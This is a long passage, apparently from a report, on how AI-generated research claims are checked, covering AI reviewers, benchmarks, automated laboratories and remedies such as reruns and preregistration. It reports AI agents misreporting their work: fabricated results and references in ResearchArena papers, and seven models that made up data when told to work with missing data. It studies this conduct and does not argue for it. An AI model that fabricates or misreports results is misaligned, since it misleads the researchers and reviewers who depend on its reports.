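In October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by the same unreleased model. That day's results included solutions to more than 300 open questions, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI says the ones without could contain errors.

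Ordinary manuscripts leave people much more to check than manuscripts with Lean proofs. If a mathematician needed a week to check one ordinary manuscript, 722 of them would take nearly 14 years. With a Lean proof, the mathematician can concentrate on the statement, which might take a morning, but would still have to find out whether the result is new and whether it matters.

OpenAI set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians in September to help review and publicise new results. One member, Martin Hairer, signed a statement by 25 Fields Medal winners that criticised the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. The group has no say in how fast OpenAI produces results, so it can't stop the company from producing more than reviewers can read.

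### Tests in the laboratory

A laboratory measurement is on the third rung. Its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the agent is, but it can check only what the instruments can detect.

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California, became the best-known example of that limit. In 2023 its creators reported that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products by how they scattered X-rays. Other chemists went through the X-ray data and argued that the laboratory hadn't discovered any new materials. They thought many of the products were probably known compounds in which different atoms share the same positions at random. The A-Lab's creators defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

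The disagreement was about what the robots had made and whether it was new; nobody disputed that they had made something. *Autonomous Research Agents* concludes that success in such a laboratory depends on identifying the product reliably. If an ordered and a disordered compound produce nearly the same measurements, the system can't correct a misidentification by running more experiments with the same instruments.

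#### Drug candidates in cells

In 2026, *Nature* published papers on two systems that propose medical hypotheses. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist has several agents that suggest, debate and rank ideas. Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, both proposes hypotheses and interprets experimental data.

Stanford researchers used Co-Scientist to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, and it suggested the cancer drug vorinostat. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that they tested the drug on liver organoids, small clusters of cells that imitate the organ. TGFβ, a protein that promotes scarring, changes how DNA is packed inside these cells, and vorinostat reduced those changes by 91 per cent. In a separate test, drug combinations that Co-Scientist proposed suppressed the growth of leukaemia cells in culture,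 according to TASS's *Разработанная в Google система научного ИИ создала новую терапию острого лейкоза*.

Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes how Robin identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. In the laboratory, the drug made retinal cells better at clearing away debris, which these cells do less well in people with the disease.

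These tests are good evidence that the drugs do something relevant in cells, but much weaker evidence that they would help patients. The 91 per cent figure refers to changes in DNA packing, and a drug could reverse those changes in an organoid without reducing scar tissue in a patient's liver. It might also be too toxic at the dose required. Only animal studies and clinical trials could answer those questions, and they take years.

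The experiments also can't confirm an agent's explanation of why a drug works. If an agent says that a drug acts through a certain protein, a cell test might show the expected effect even though the drug acts through a different protein. Testing the explanation would require another experiment, such as removing the proposed protein and checking whether the effect disappears.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), autonomous systems that make new discoveries with limited human guidance are gaining traction but are still at an early stage. In both of these projects, people chose the disease.

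#### An enzyme system with a four-year history

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. This is probably the discovery that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a potential successor to CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. But a research group in Copenhagen said that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, the New York Times later reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

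Laboratory work can show what the enzymes do, but it can't settle this dispute. If the findings the group shared influenced Claude's answer, the system may be real and useful but not Claude's discovery. Claude might also have found it independently. But if the Copenhagen group already knew about the system, it wasn't new to people in the sense Takagi requires, however Claude arrived at it.

The usual way to check novelty is to search the published literature, but in this case a search would find nothing if the earlier group hadn't published yet. Human scientists can scoop each other in the same way, but they usually know who told them what. A model may have received unpublished findings from thousands of people, and a user who gets an idea from it can't trace the source.

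### Why a benchmark gain can mislead

In machine learning, researchers mostly support their claims with benchmark scores, which are on the second rung. A score is objective, but it can rise for reasons other than a better method.

Noise is the simplest of these. In the original arithmetic project, the 1.3-point gap came from only three runs on each side. The standard deviations, which measure how much the scores vary between runs, were about 0.95 points for the old data and 0.70 for the new. The uncertainty in the gap between the two averages, called its standard error, is

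SE = √(0.95²/3 + 0.70²/3) ≈ 0.68

The gap is less than twice its standard error, which isn't convincing with so few runs. The group could do only six. If deleting copies really adds 1.3 points, the group would need about 16 runs, eight on each side, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Selecting the best of many results makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent tries 20 changes to the training data, none of which has any effect, and trains one model with each. The scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The best of 20 such scores will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so the best model will appear to gain about 1.5 points (1.87 × 0.8), more than the 1.3 points in the original project.

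A reader who sees only the winning run can't tell that it was picked from many, because the 1.5 points were really measured and the logs for that run are in order. To judge the result, a checker has to know how many other runs there were, or train the winning version again several times. With retraining, the apparent gain would shrink to around zero.

A leak occurs when test questions and their answers end up in the training data. The model can then recall the answers instead of working them out. One way to detect this is to test the model on new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites GSM1k, a fresh set of school arithmetic problems on which some models' accuracy was up to 8 per cent lower than on the original benchmark. An agent with web access can also find answers during the test, even if they weren't in its training data. Statistical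 methods can also be used to detect whether a model has memorised a test, but they are noisy, and researchers disagree about how far to trust them.

A comparison can also favour the new method because the old one was tuned less. An agent might try 30 settings for its own method but run the established one with settings from a paper that used a different model. The extra tuning alone could then explain why the new method did better. According to the survey, some claimed efficiency gains disappear when both methods get the same budget.

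Rerunning an experiment guards well against noise and selection, because a lucky result is unlikely to repeat. It doesn't catch leaked answers or a poorly tuned baseline, which produce the same gain every time. To find those, someone has to read the data and the code and think about what might have gone wrong. An automatic rerun could therefore repeatedly confirm a false claim.

### How much work is waiting for a check?

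Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the biggest question for policymakers and science funders as how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Cory-Wright's opinion article *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* argues that generating ideas is no longer the main constraint on science.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of scientists with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and a list of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. The researchers came from Google, Google DeepMind, the MIT FutureTech group and several universities. They found that scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spent a lot of time checking AI output.

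Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41 per cent of the 637 scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

A backlog like this could also arise if money for experiments became scarcer or if the scientists were adding weaker ideas to their lists. In an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said the team hadn't looked at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering. The answers are self-reports from scientists in the United States and Britain, whom the team recruited through online panels. Frequent AI users may be overrepresented, and several members of the team work for a company that sells AI.

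A backlog of untested hypotheses also differs somewhat from a shortage of verification. A biologist with forty ideas and one laboratory lacks the people and equipment to run experiments, which this report treats as partly a problem of execution. Execution and verification are hard to separate in laboratory fields, because the experiment that carries out an idea is also the first real check on it. The survey shows that the later stages of research are under pressure, but it can't show how much of that pressure comes from deciding whether finished results are true.

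The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Among those who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI outputs, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. A scientist who saved seven hours and spent about a quarter of that time checking would lose about an hour and three-quarters, but still come out more than five hours ahead.

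*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), examined over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the model to clarify, check or revise its output, and did so more often when a request needed greater scientific expertise. Most of this checking probably has little to do with new scientific claims, since reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. It could mean testing a piece of code or making sure that a summary matches the paper. The scientists may also have checked other answers elsewhere, so the figure doesn't measure how much they accepted on trust.

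Automated laboratories could reduce the backlog by running more experiments, but so far they cover only a small part of science. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who builds virtual laboratories run by AI agents, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are mostly in chemistry. Animal studies are much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

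## How reliably do AI systems check research?

If AI systems could check research as easily as they produce it, the backlog of untested claims would matter much less. Researchers measure this ability in several ways. They compare an AI reviewer's verdicts with a conference's past decisions. They plant errors in papers, or collect errors people have already found, and count how many a model notices. They also have agents repeat an experiment to see whether the result replicates, and ask models to compare a paper's claims with its code and logs.

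A high score on one of these tests is weak evidence that a system would do well on the others. Suppose a conference accepted a paper making the false claim about rewritten web pages. An AI reviewer that also accepted the paper would gain a point for agreeing with the conference, and an agent that repeated the experiment would reproduce the reported rise in scores. Only a checker that noticed the corrected sums would find the mistake.

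### Agreement with human reviewers

The AI Scientist reviews the papers it writes, using an automated reviewer built by Lu and colleagues. A language model writes five separate reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines, then reads all five and makes the final decision. Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2024, and on a second set from 2025 that the model could not have seen in training.

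Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because conferences reject most papers. ICLR had rejected about 65 per cent of the older papers in the test, so a program that rejected everything would have been right 65 per cent of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving accepted and rejected papers equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ (*A* + *R*)

Here *A* is the share of the conference's accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts, and *R* is the share of its rejected papers that the reviewer also rejects. A reviewer that rejects every paper has an *A* of 0 and an *R* of 1, so its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin.

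| | Accepted papers it accepted | Rejected papers it rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 83% | 55% | 69% |
| Automated reviewer, 2025 papers | 83% | 48% | 66% |
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 83% | 66% |

The human figures come from the NeurIPS experiment in which two committees reviewed the same papers, so they measure how well one committee's decisions predicted the other's. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The automated reviewer did about as well overall but made the opposite mistake, accepting about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected.

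Letting bad papers through is the more serious mistake for a system that works alone. Out of 1,000 papers like the older ones, the automated reviewer would accept about 290 of the 350 that ICLR accepted and about 290 of the 650 that it rejected, so half of the papers it accepted would be ones ICLR had rejected. Its plain accuracy on these papers was 65 per cent, the same as it would have achieved by rejecting all of them.

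Even perfect agreement with a conference's decisions wouldn't show that an AI reviewer can detect false claims. Human reviewers also consider how interesting, clear and new a paper is, and they seldom rerun the experiments. If they accept a paper with a faulty result, an AI reviewer that catches the fault and rejects it is marked wrong. Lu and colleagues used their reviewer's scores as evidence that The AI Scientist writes better papers with newer models. The papers may well be better, but a reviewer that sees only the text could also score them higher just for being more persuasively written.

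The evidence on how well AI systems judge proposals is mixed. Bao and colleagues found that model judges agreed only weakly with scientists about ideas. But in *IdeaScientist* (2026), the scores of the three best model judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of two experts' scores on 50 proposals, while the two experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56. This comparison slightly favors the models, because the average of two people's scores is less noisy than one person's. A third expert who agreed with each of the two as well as they agreed with each other would correlate with their average at about 0.63.

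### A tendency to approve

Other AI reviewers are lenient too. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can reject a badly designed study before anyone runs it. It used papers submitted to ICLR from 2022 to 2026 whose reviewers largely agreed about whether the methods were sound. A language model reduced each paper to a proposal, with the hypothesis and planned experiments but no results. Twelve models then judged all the proposals, 641 of them sound and 458 unsound.

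The models received the proposals once with ordinary instructions and once with strict instructions to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong. The table shows the averages, with balanced accuracy calculated from the other two columns.

| Instructions | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
| Strict | 19.9% | 36.2% | 58.2% |

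Under the strict instructions, the models rejected more proposals, but on average they were no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. GPT-5.4, the best judge under the ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal under the strict ones. Claude Opus 4.6 improved, with its balanced accuracy rising from about 63 per cent to 69 per cent. The right wording can therefore help some models, but a user would need to test them on proposals of known quality to find out which ones.

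The ICLR reviewers had read the full papers, so they may have marked down faults that weren't visible in the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore asked twelve researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. With ordinary instructions, the models still approved 64.8 per cent of the proposals that these experts considered unsound. Only one expert judged each proposal, so the study can't show how often a second expert would have disagreed.

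Models notice obvious faults. When the researchers altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer tested their hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 to 1 per cent. The unsound proposals it approved presumably had subtler problems.

### Papers with no experiments behind them

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept papers that an agent had written about experiments that never took place. Three models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, scored the papers. The researchers used 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to set a pass mark that matched the conference's acceptance rate of about 32 per cent. At that mark, the reviewers accepted between 32 and 67 per cent of the fabricated papers, depending on how the agent presented them. At a slightly lower mark, they accepted up to 82 per cent.

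The reviewers often found problems in a paper and accepted it anyway. When o3 raised a concern about a paper's integrity, it still gave the paper a passing score roughly a quarter to half of the time. Similarly, in the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer found many real flaws that the agents didn't fix.

Telling the reviewers to look for fabrication didn't solve this. In a test with 50 fabricated and 50 real papers, they gave warnings about 86 per cent of the papers with the instruction and 57 per cent without it. But they also accepted more papers with the instruction, 44 per cent compared with 28 per cent. Many of the warnings must have been false alarms, because half of the papers were real. When o3's only task was to detect fabrication, it flagged 98 per cent of the fabricated papers and 84 per cent of the real ones.

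These reviewers were models from 2025, and newer ones might be harder to fool. But even a better model can't tell from the text alone whether a plausible number came from an experiment. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) similarly argues that a judge that reads only the final text can't tell whether anyone compared a claim with earlier work.

### Reviewing a paper together with its files

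Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared reviews of papers alone with reviews that included the files in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026). They built a simple scaffold, ResearchArena, and tested three agents: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 computer science topics, from operating systems to computer vision. It received short guidelines, then chose an idea, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. The agents produced 117 papers, which cost about $9 each.

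An existing tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, scored the papers without seeing any other files. The three agents then reviewed every paper with read-only access to the code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper along with its files and reviews, focusing on whether the numbers and references were genuine.

Judging from the papers alone, the reviewing tool gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the 5.42 it would give the average human submission to ICLR 2025. But its scores barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Human papers that ICLR had accepted scored only 0.25 points higher than those it had rejected, compared with a gap of 1.52 points in the human reviewers' scores. The tool's written reviews favoured accepting 76 per cent of the accepted papers and 52 per cent of the rejected ones, a balanced accuracy of 62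 per cent.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with the files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that contradicted their own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that didn't follow their plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues group the problems into three failure modes:

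- Fabricated results are numbers that don't match the output files, or descriptions of methods that the code doesn't contain. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons that it had never run.
- Underpowered experiments are too small to support a conclusion. An agent might use one small dataset, or run an experiment once when the result depends partly on chance.
- A mismatch between plan and execution occurs when the agent leaves out something it had planned, such as a comparison with an existing method.

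An honestly reported paper can still rest on weak experiments. Codex's papers rarely contradicted their files, but 41 per cent relied on experiments that were too small, which Codex often described as pilot studies. A checker that only compared a paper's numbers with its files would pass these papers. Much more powerful hardware didn't help. When Codex used it to repeat the eight topics that needed GPUs, its average score with the files fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

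Access to the files may not fully explain the lower scores, because the reviewers and their instructions also changed. The human papers might also have lost points, but nobody reviewed them with their files. The researchers' own inspection is stronger evidence, because checking a reported number against the results file takes little judgment. They concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. Newer agents may fabricate less, since Claude Opus 4.8 reported its results honestly in the shadow evaluations.

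### When the code does something else

A paper's numbers can match its files even though the code doesn't do what the paper says. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) tested whether models can find such mismatches. They collected 92 real ones that people had reported online or discovered while trying to reproduce a paper. In one, the paper described adjusting a model's internal values by amounts of any size, but the code limited those amounts to between 0 and 1. They also had GPT-5 create 543 more mismatches by changing the code behind papers in several fields. They didn't count ordinary bugs as mismatches.

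The best of the 22 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 real mismatches (46.7 per cent). This figure may be too optimistic, because the test could only include mismatches that people had already noticed. When the best models reported a mismatch, they were usually right.

Finding a mismatch between a paper and its code seems to be much harder than confirming one. When the researchers built the dataset, they showed Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 a report of each mismatch, asked whether it was real, and settled any disagreements themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore probably recognise many of the mismatches that it later failed to find. In the test, it had to search a paper and its code, typically about 57,000 tokens in total, without knowing whether or where there was a problem.

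Models had particular trouble with steps in the code that the paper never mentions. *Dude* (2026) suggests this is because going through the paper's claims one by one doesn't direct a checker to steps the paper leaves out. In its method, some agents therefore start from the paper and others from the code, and their findings are then compared. *Dude* reports that this finds more real mismatches with fewer false alarms.

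AI systems have had mixed success at finding errors planted in research. Baumgärtner and Gurevych describe two earlier studies in which researchers altered papers so that the main claims no longer held, and models missed most of the changes. The AI auditors in Kanke's study caught most of the planted defects, but the experiments they checked were small, so they probably had much less to search through than in a full paper.

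### What AI research systems let others check

Outsiders can make these comparisons only if they have the files. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, by Ding and colleagues, audits 24 AI research systems, mostly for machine learning and other computational research.

Developers released the code for 20 of the 24 systems (83 per cent). They released execution traces or random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, for only nine (38 per cent), so outsiders often couldn't repeat a particular run. Developers reported a way of checking whether results were new for nine systems. For 16, they disclosed how they had chosen which results to report, which readers need to know to judge whether the best result was a fluke. The auditors didn't try to run any of the code, so the share of systems with working code could be lower than 83 per cent.

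Nine of the audited systems used their results to decide what to do next. Seven of them relied on an internal score or similar measure, and the public material for another didn't show how it made the decision. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system from 2020, had an externally validated check inside its loop, because a physical measurement determined the next experiment. CAMEO predates language-model agents, so no language-model system in the audit met this standard. The standard is strict. ChatBattery's final candidate material was made in a laboratory, but this didn't count because the laboratory result didn't guide the earlier steps.

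For now, the figure for released code is much more reliable than the figure for novelty checks or the count of systems with closed loops. One person coded all the systems from the full papers, and a second person coded ten of them again from the abstracts alone. They agreed 90 per cent of the time about which files the systems had released, 60 per cent about novelty checks and the selection of results, and 50 per cent about how autonomous a system was. Abstracts often leave out such details, so the two might have agreed more if both had read the full papers.

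### Which errors survive the remedies?

#### Rerunning the code

Rerunning the code on a clean machine exposes numbers that no program produced. This check would probably have caught many of the fabricated results in ResearchArena. Kanke's study shows that software can do it automatically for hundreds of small experiments, though rerunning a large training job could cost as much as the original research.

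*Position* (2026) proposes a server that would rerun the code behind submitted papers, and an AI auditor that would look for hard-coded outputs, where the program just prints the desired number. The system is untested, but the auditor is a sensible addition because a hard-coded number comes out the same in every rerun. Kong and colleagues note that code implementing the wrong method may run without any error, so a rerun can miss that problem too.

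#### Separate checkers

Separate checks can help when a model judges something correctly but doesn't report it. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether anyone had studied 40 open research questions taken from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 per cent of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers. Models tended to overstate what related papers had shown, which made the questions sound partly answered. They recognised most of these overstatements when they checked the full text of the papers separately. A fixed answer format that combined Astra's judgment with these checks raised the share of answers that plainly called the question unstudied to 95 per cent.

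This large improvement solves only part of the problem of checking novelty. All 40 questions were open, so a model that called everything new would have scored 100 per cent. Zyskind also tested questions that earlier papers had answered, and models identified 88 to 100 per cent of them, but only after receiving the papers with the answers. The hardest part of a novelty check is often finding an obscure earlier paper.

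Checkers also have to be independent. Suppose three checkers each miss a certain kind of flaw 40 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it only 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4³), but if they always miss it in the same papers, the figure stays at 40 per cent. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, models tend to prefer text they wrote, and a panel of judges corrects this only as far as its members differ from the model that wrote the paper being judged.

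An earlier opinion can influence an AI checker even when the checker can see the evidence. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge checked whether an agent had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. But when it was given a false warning from an earlier "expert" check, it deferred to the warning, marked the work as failed and lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70. This suggests that a second checker should reach its own verdict before it sees the first checker's.

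#### Fixing predictions in advance

Researchers can preregister a study, which means writing down, before they see any results, what they expect and how they will test it. This makes it harder for an agent to try 20 changes and then present the luckiest one as its original idea. Suppose none of the 20 changes works, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A reader who knows about all 20 can demand a stricter test. If each change has only a 0.25 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes falls to about 5 per cent.

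Preregistration only works if somebody compares the study with its plan. The ResearchArena agents had to write down a testable hypothesis, success criteria and a plan for their experiments, but in 24 per cent of the papers they didn't follow the plan. The plan also has to be kept where the agent can't change it after seeing the results. Kanke's study handled both problems by locking the predictions and having software check them. But an agent can still choose a prediction that is almost certain to come true, and a flawed experiment can confirm a prediction for the wrong reason. For example, the agent that rewrote the web pages could have correctly predicted a rise in arithmetic scores.

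#### Linking claims to data

Every number in a paper could link to the run that produced it, and every statement about earlier work to its source. Some systems already keep the necessary records. *FARS* (2026) preserved the proposals, code, logs and results behind all 166 papers from its first public deployment. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) replaces the ordinary paper with a structured package that an agent can search and run. It reports that agents reproduce and extend research better with these packages than with a paper and its code.

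Links make it much easier to find a number that doesn't match its source, but they depend on complete and accurate records. *Autonomous Research Agents* explains that a logging tool records only the steps it can observe, and that nobody has to compare the log with the paper. A model may also make up a tool's output without running the tool. One method uses activity inside the model to detect this and other faulty tool calls, but it is right only about 85 per cent of the time.

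A claim can also match its source when the source is wrong. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) uses the example of ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs out with use. Many early experiments supported it, but in 2016 a large study across several laboratories failed to replicate the effect. An AI system that relied on the earlier literature could propose a new treatment based on ego depletion and support every sentence with a real citation. If other systems then cited that proposal as independent evidence, the theory would appear to gain support without anyone running a new experiment.

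## Is verification the hardest of the obstacles?

Many researchers consider verification the hardest obstacle, partly because a system that builds on a false theory can repeat the mistake in every later paper. Others say the hardest is choosing the question, judgment during a project, or computing power. Part of the disagreement is about the word "hardest", which can mean the ability AI systems will take longest to learn, the work that delays a project most, or the weakness that does the most damage without supervision. Verification could easily be the most damaging weakness without being the slowest to improve.

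### The case for verification

A new claim has no known correct answer to check it against. Software can test an agent's copy of an existing program by comparing its output with the original's. But to verify an agent's claim that clear prose helps a model learn arithmetic, a checker has to think of other explanations and rule them out, and nobody can list them all.

Producing work faster also doesn't reduce the time needed to check it. Kong and colleagues find that at every stage of research, AI systems can often produce plausible work faster than they can show it to be correct. They give the example of FARS, which produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or one every 2.3 hours. If a person needed one working day to check each paper, those nine and a half days of output would take 100 working days to check. Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, points out that scientists might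 never notice a real breakthrough among millions of AI-written papers. Laboratory experiments and fieldwork also don't get cheaper when hypotheses do.

Without a reliable check, errors carry over into later work, and agents may introduce errors themselves. In their survey of 1,250 papers on self-improving AI, Chen and colleagues describe a test in which seven leading models had to work with missing data. All seven made up data instead of reporting that the task was impossible, and they differed only in whether they admitted doing so.

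The last part of the case is that developers improve a model by rewarding good answers, so they need a way to recognise them. Google DeepMind had an unusually good one for AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein shapes. By 2020 laboratories had measured about 170,000 protein structures over 50 years, and a regular competition scored predictions against structures its organisers had withheld. In *Does AI speed up research?*, an article by two research assistants, Iyer reports that the top scores rose from about 60 per cent in the 2010s to around 90 in 2020. There is no similar collection showing which research questions were worth asking.

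Across the work they survey, Chen and colleagues also find that models trained on their own output tend to improve in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and to get worse where nothing can check them. If a model's own confidence determines the reward, training reinforces the mistakes made with the most confidence.

The survey describes this pattern only qualitatively, and mathematics and programming may also be easier to learn for other reasons. It gives more direct evidence from an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount that changed between rounds fell by 55 per cent, but a single outside check in the third round got the work moving again.

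### What a better checker is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on the checker. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 claims, of which 100 are good, meaning correct, supported by the evidence and new. A checker judges good and bad claims correctly 66 per cent of the time, which was the balanced accuracy of The AI Scientist's reviewer on papers from 2025. The share of accepted claims that are good is

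*Ga* / (*Ga* + *Bf*)

Here *G* and *B* are the numbers of good and bad claims, *a* is the share of good claims the checker accepts, and *f* is the share of bad claims it accepts. The checker accepts 66 good claims and 306 bad ones (34 per cent of 900), so only 18 per cent of the accepted claims are good. The table shows what happens if the ideas or the checker improve.

| | Good claims accepted | Bad claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are good |
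|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 66 | 306 | 18% |
| Twice as many good claims | 132 | 272 | 33% |
| False acceptances cut from 34% to 5% | 66 | 45 | 59% |
| Both changes | 132 | 40 | 77% |

The better checker makes the accepted claims much more trustworthy, and the advantage grows when later work depends on several of them. If a project relies on three accepted claims picked at random, the chance that all three are good is 0.6 per cent at the starting point, 3.5 per cent with twice as many good claims, and 21 per cent with the better checker.

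But doubling the number of good claims also doubles the number of good claims accepted, while the better checker leaves that number unchanged. Which is better depends on how much harm a false claim does. If each accepted good claim is worth 1 and each accepted bad one does harm *c*, doubling the good claims gives a total value of 132 − 272*c*, and the better checker gives 66 − 45*c*. The better checker is worth more when a false claim does more than about 29 per cent as much harm as a good claim does good.

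The table also compares changes of very different sizes. False acceptances fall by a factor of almost seven, from 34 to 5 per cent, while the number of good claims only doubles. If false acceptances were only halved, 30 per cent of accepted claims would be good, slightly less than the share from doubling the number of good claims. The example therefore can't show by itself that verification is the harder problem.

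It also assumes that the total stays at 1,000, that all bad claims are equally hard to catch, and that a stricter checker still accepts 66 per cent of the good claims. The last assumption is the most doubtful. When Ho and colleagues told models to judge research proposals strictly, the models approved far fewer unsound proposals but also far fewer sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 proposals were sound, the strict instructions would reduce the number of sound proposals approved from 92 to 36, while the share of approved proposals that were sound would rise only from 12 to 17 per cent.

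A checker can't help if none of the ideas are good, because even a perfect one would reject them all. If half of the 1,000 claims were good, however, 66 per cent of those the original checker accepted would be good. Verification matters most when good claims are rare, which is likely when a system can easily generate thousands of ideas.

### What AI researchers expected

Field and colleagues held 25 interviews with AI researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen participants separated ideas from execution, and many of them expected ideas to be harder for AI systems. Some called the missing ability creativity, and others called it research taste. Two participants thought the hard part was validating ideas, and pointed out that a model can easily produce many of them.

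These answers overlap more than their labels suggest. One PhD student doubted that the models of the time could produce ideas that change a field, giving as the first reason that such ideas are very difficult to evaluate. The student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. A researcher at a leading AI company described a threshold that also depends on evaluation, saying that human time will stop being a major constraint on progress once a model can rank its own answers.

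The interviews are a useful record of how the participants reasoned, but they can't show what researchers in general believed. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 took part, ten of whom came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. A single researcher sorted the answers into themes. Someone who never mentioned validation might still have ranked it first if asked directly. All the interviews also took place before the rapid rise in TasteVal scores that began in December 2025, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

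### Choosing what to ask

A system could check its results perfectly and still spend years on a question that doesn't matter. Suppose everyone who uses the small arithmetic model has given it a calculator. An agent could keep raising the model's score, and no test of those gains would show that the project no longer served a purpose.

Chen and colleagues make this objection by separating two abilities involved in setting research directions. The first is judging whether a proposed direction is sound and deserves resources, which is a kind of verification that researchers can build tests for. The second is deciding which questions to consider and noticing when an old question is no longer worth answering, which comes before any verification. They also cite a paper that warns AI scientists against the McNamara fallacy, the habit of letting what is easy to measure displace what is important.

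The A-Evolve-Training system ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter language model for several weeks without human help, and it placed eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Partway through, it detected that its own measure of progress was reaching record highs while its results on the outside target weren't improving, and it began to treat high scores on its own measure as a warning sign. This is impressive verification, but people had set the objective, and nothing in the run required the system to assess whether the leaderboard was a worthwhile target.

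The objection is right that better checkers wouldn't solve this problem. But it is much harder to show that AI systems are worse at choosing questions than at verifying claims, because there is little to measure their choices against. In Baig and colleagues' study, safety researchers showed almost no agreement on most pairs of proposals, and Hall and Myers's graders disagreed about which political science questions were good.

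Chen and colleagues suggest a test in which researchers give a system outdated or badly chosen objectives and check whether it detects the problem. A good system might abandon a line of work while its score was still rising, and later events could show whether stopping was right. In July 2026, they considered such a benchmark feasible but said none existed.

Iyer's article ranks research taste as the main bottleneck, partly because developers can't easily build training exercises for choosing ideas when nobody can rerun the history of science to see where another choice would have led. This is a reason to expect slow progress on choosing questions, but it is also a verification problem, because developers lack a way to score the choice.

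Tan raises a different kind of objection, that people decide which problems are important according to their values and that nobody can hold a machine accountable for its choice. If he is right, people should decide how a society spends its research budget, but it doesn't follow that an AI system would choose problems badly.

### Judgment during a project

The shadow evaluations are the best evidence that AI systems mainly lack judgment while doing the work. The agents kept to their approach even after their own reviewer had raised many of the same objections as the human experts. A checker that only repeated those objections would probably not have saved either paper.

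But a better checker might have helped in another way. The agents' reviewer rejected every draft, which gave them little information about which of two directions was more promising. Recognising a fatal fault is part of verification, and a reviewer that told the agents when a fault was fatal and couldn't be fixed with more caveats would have given them much better information.

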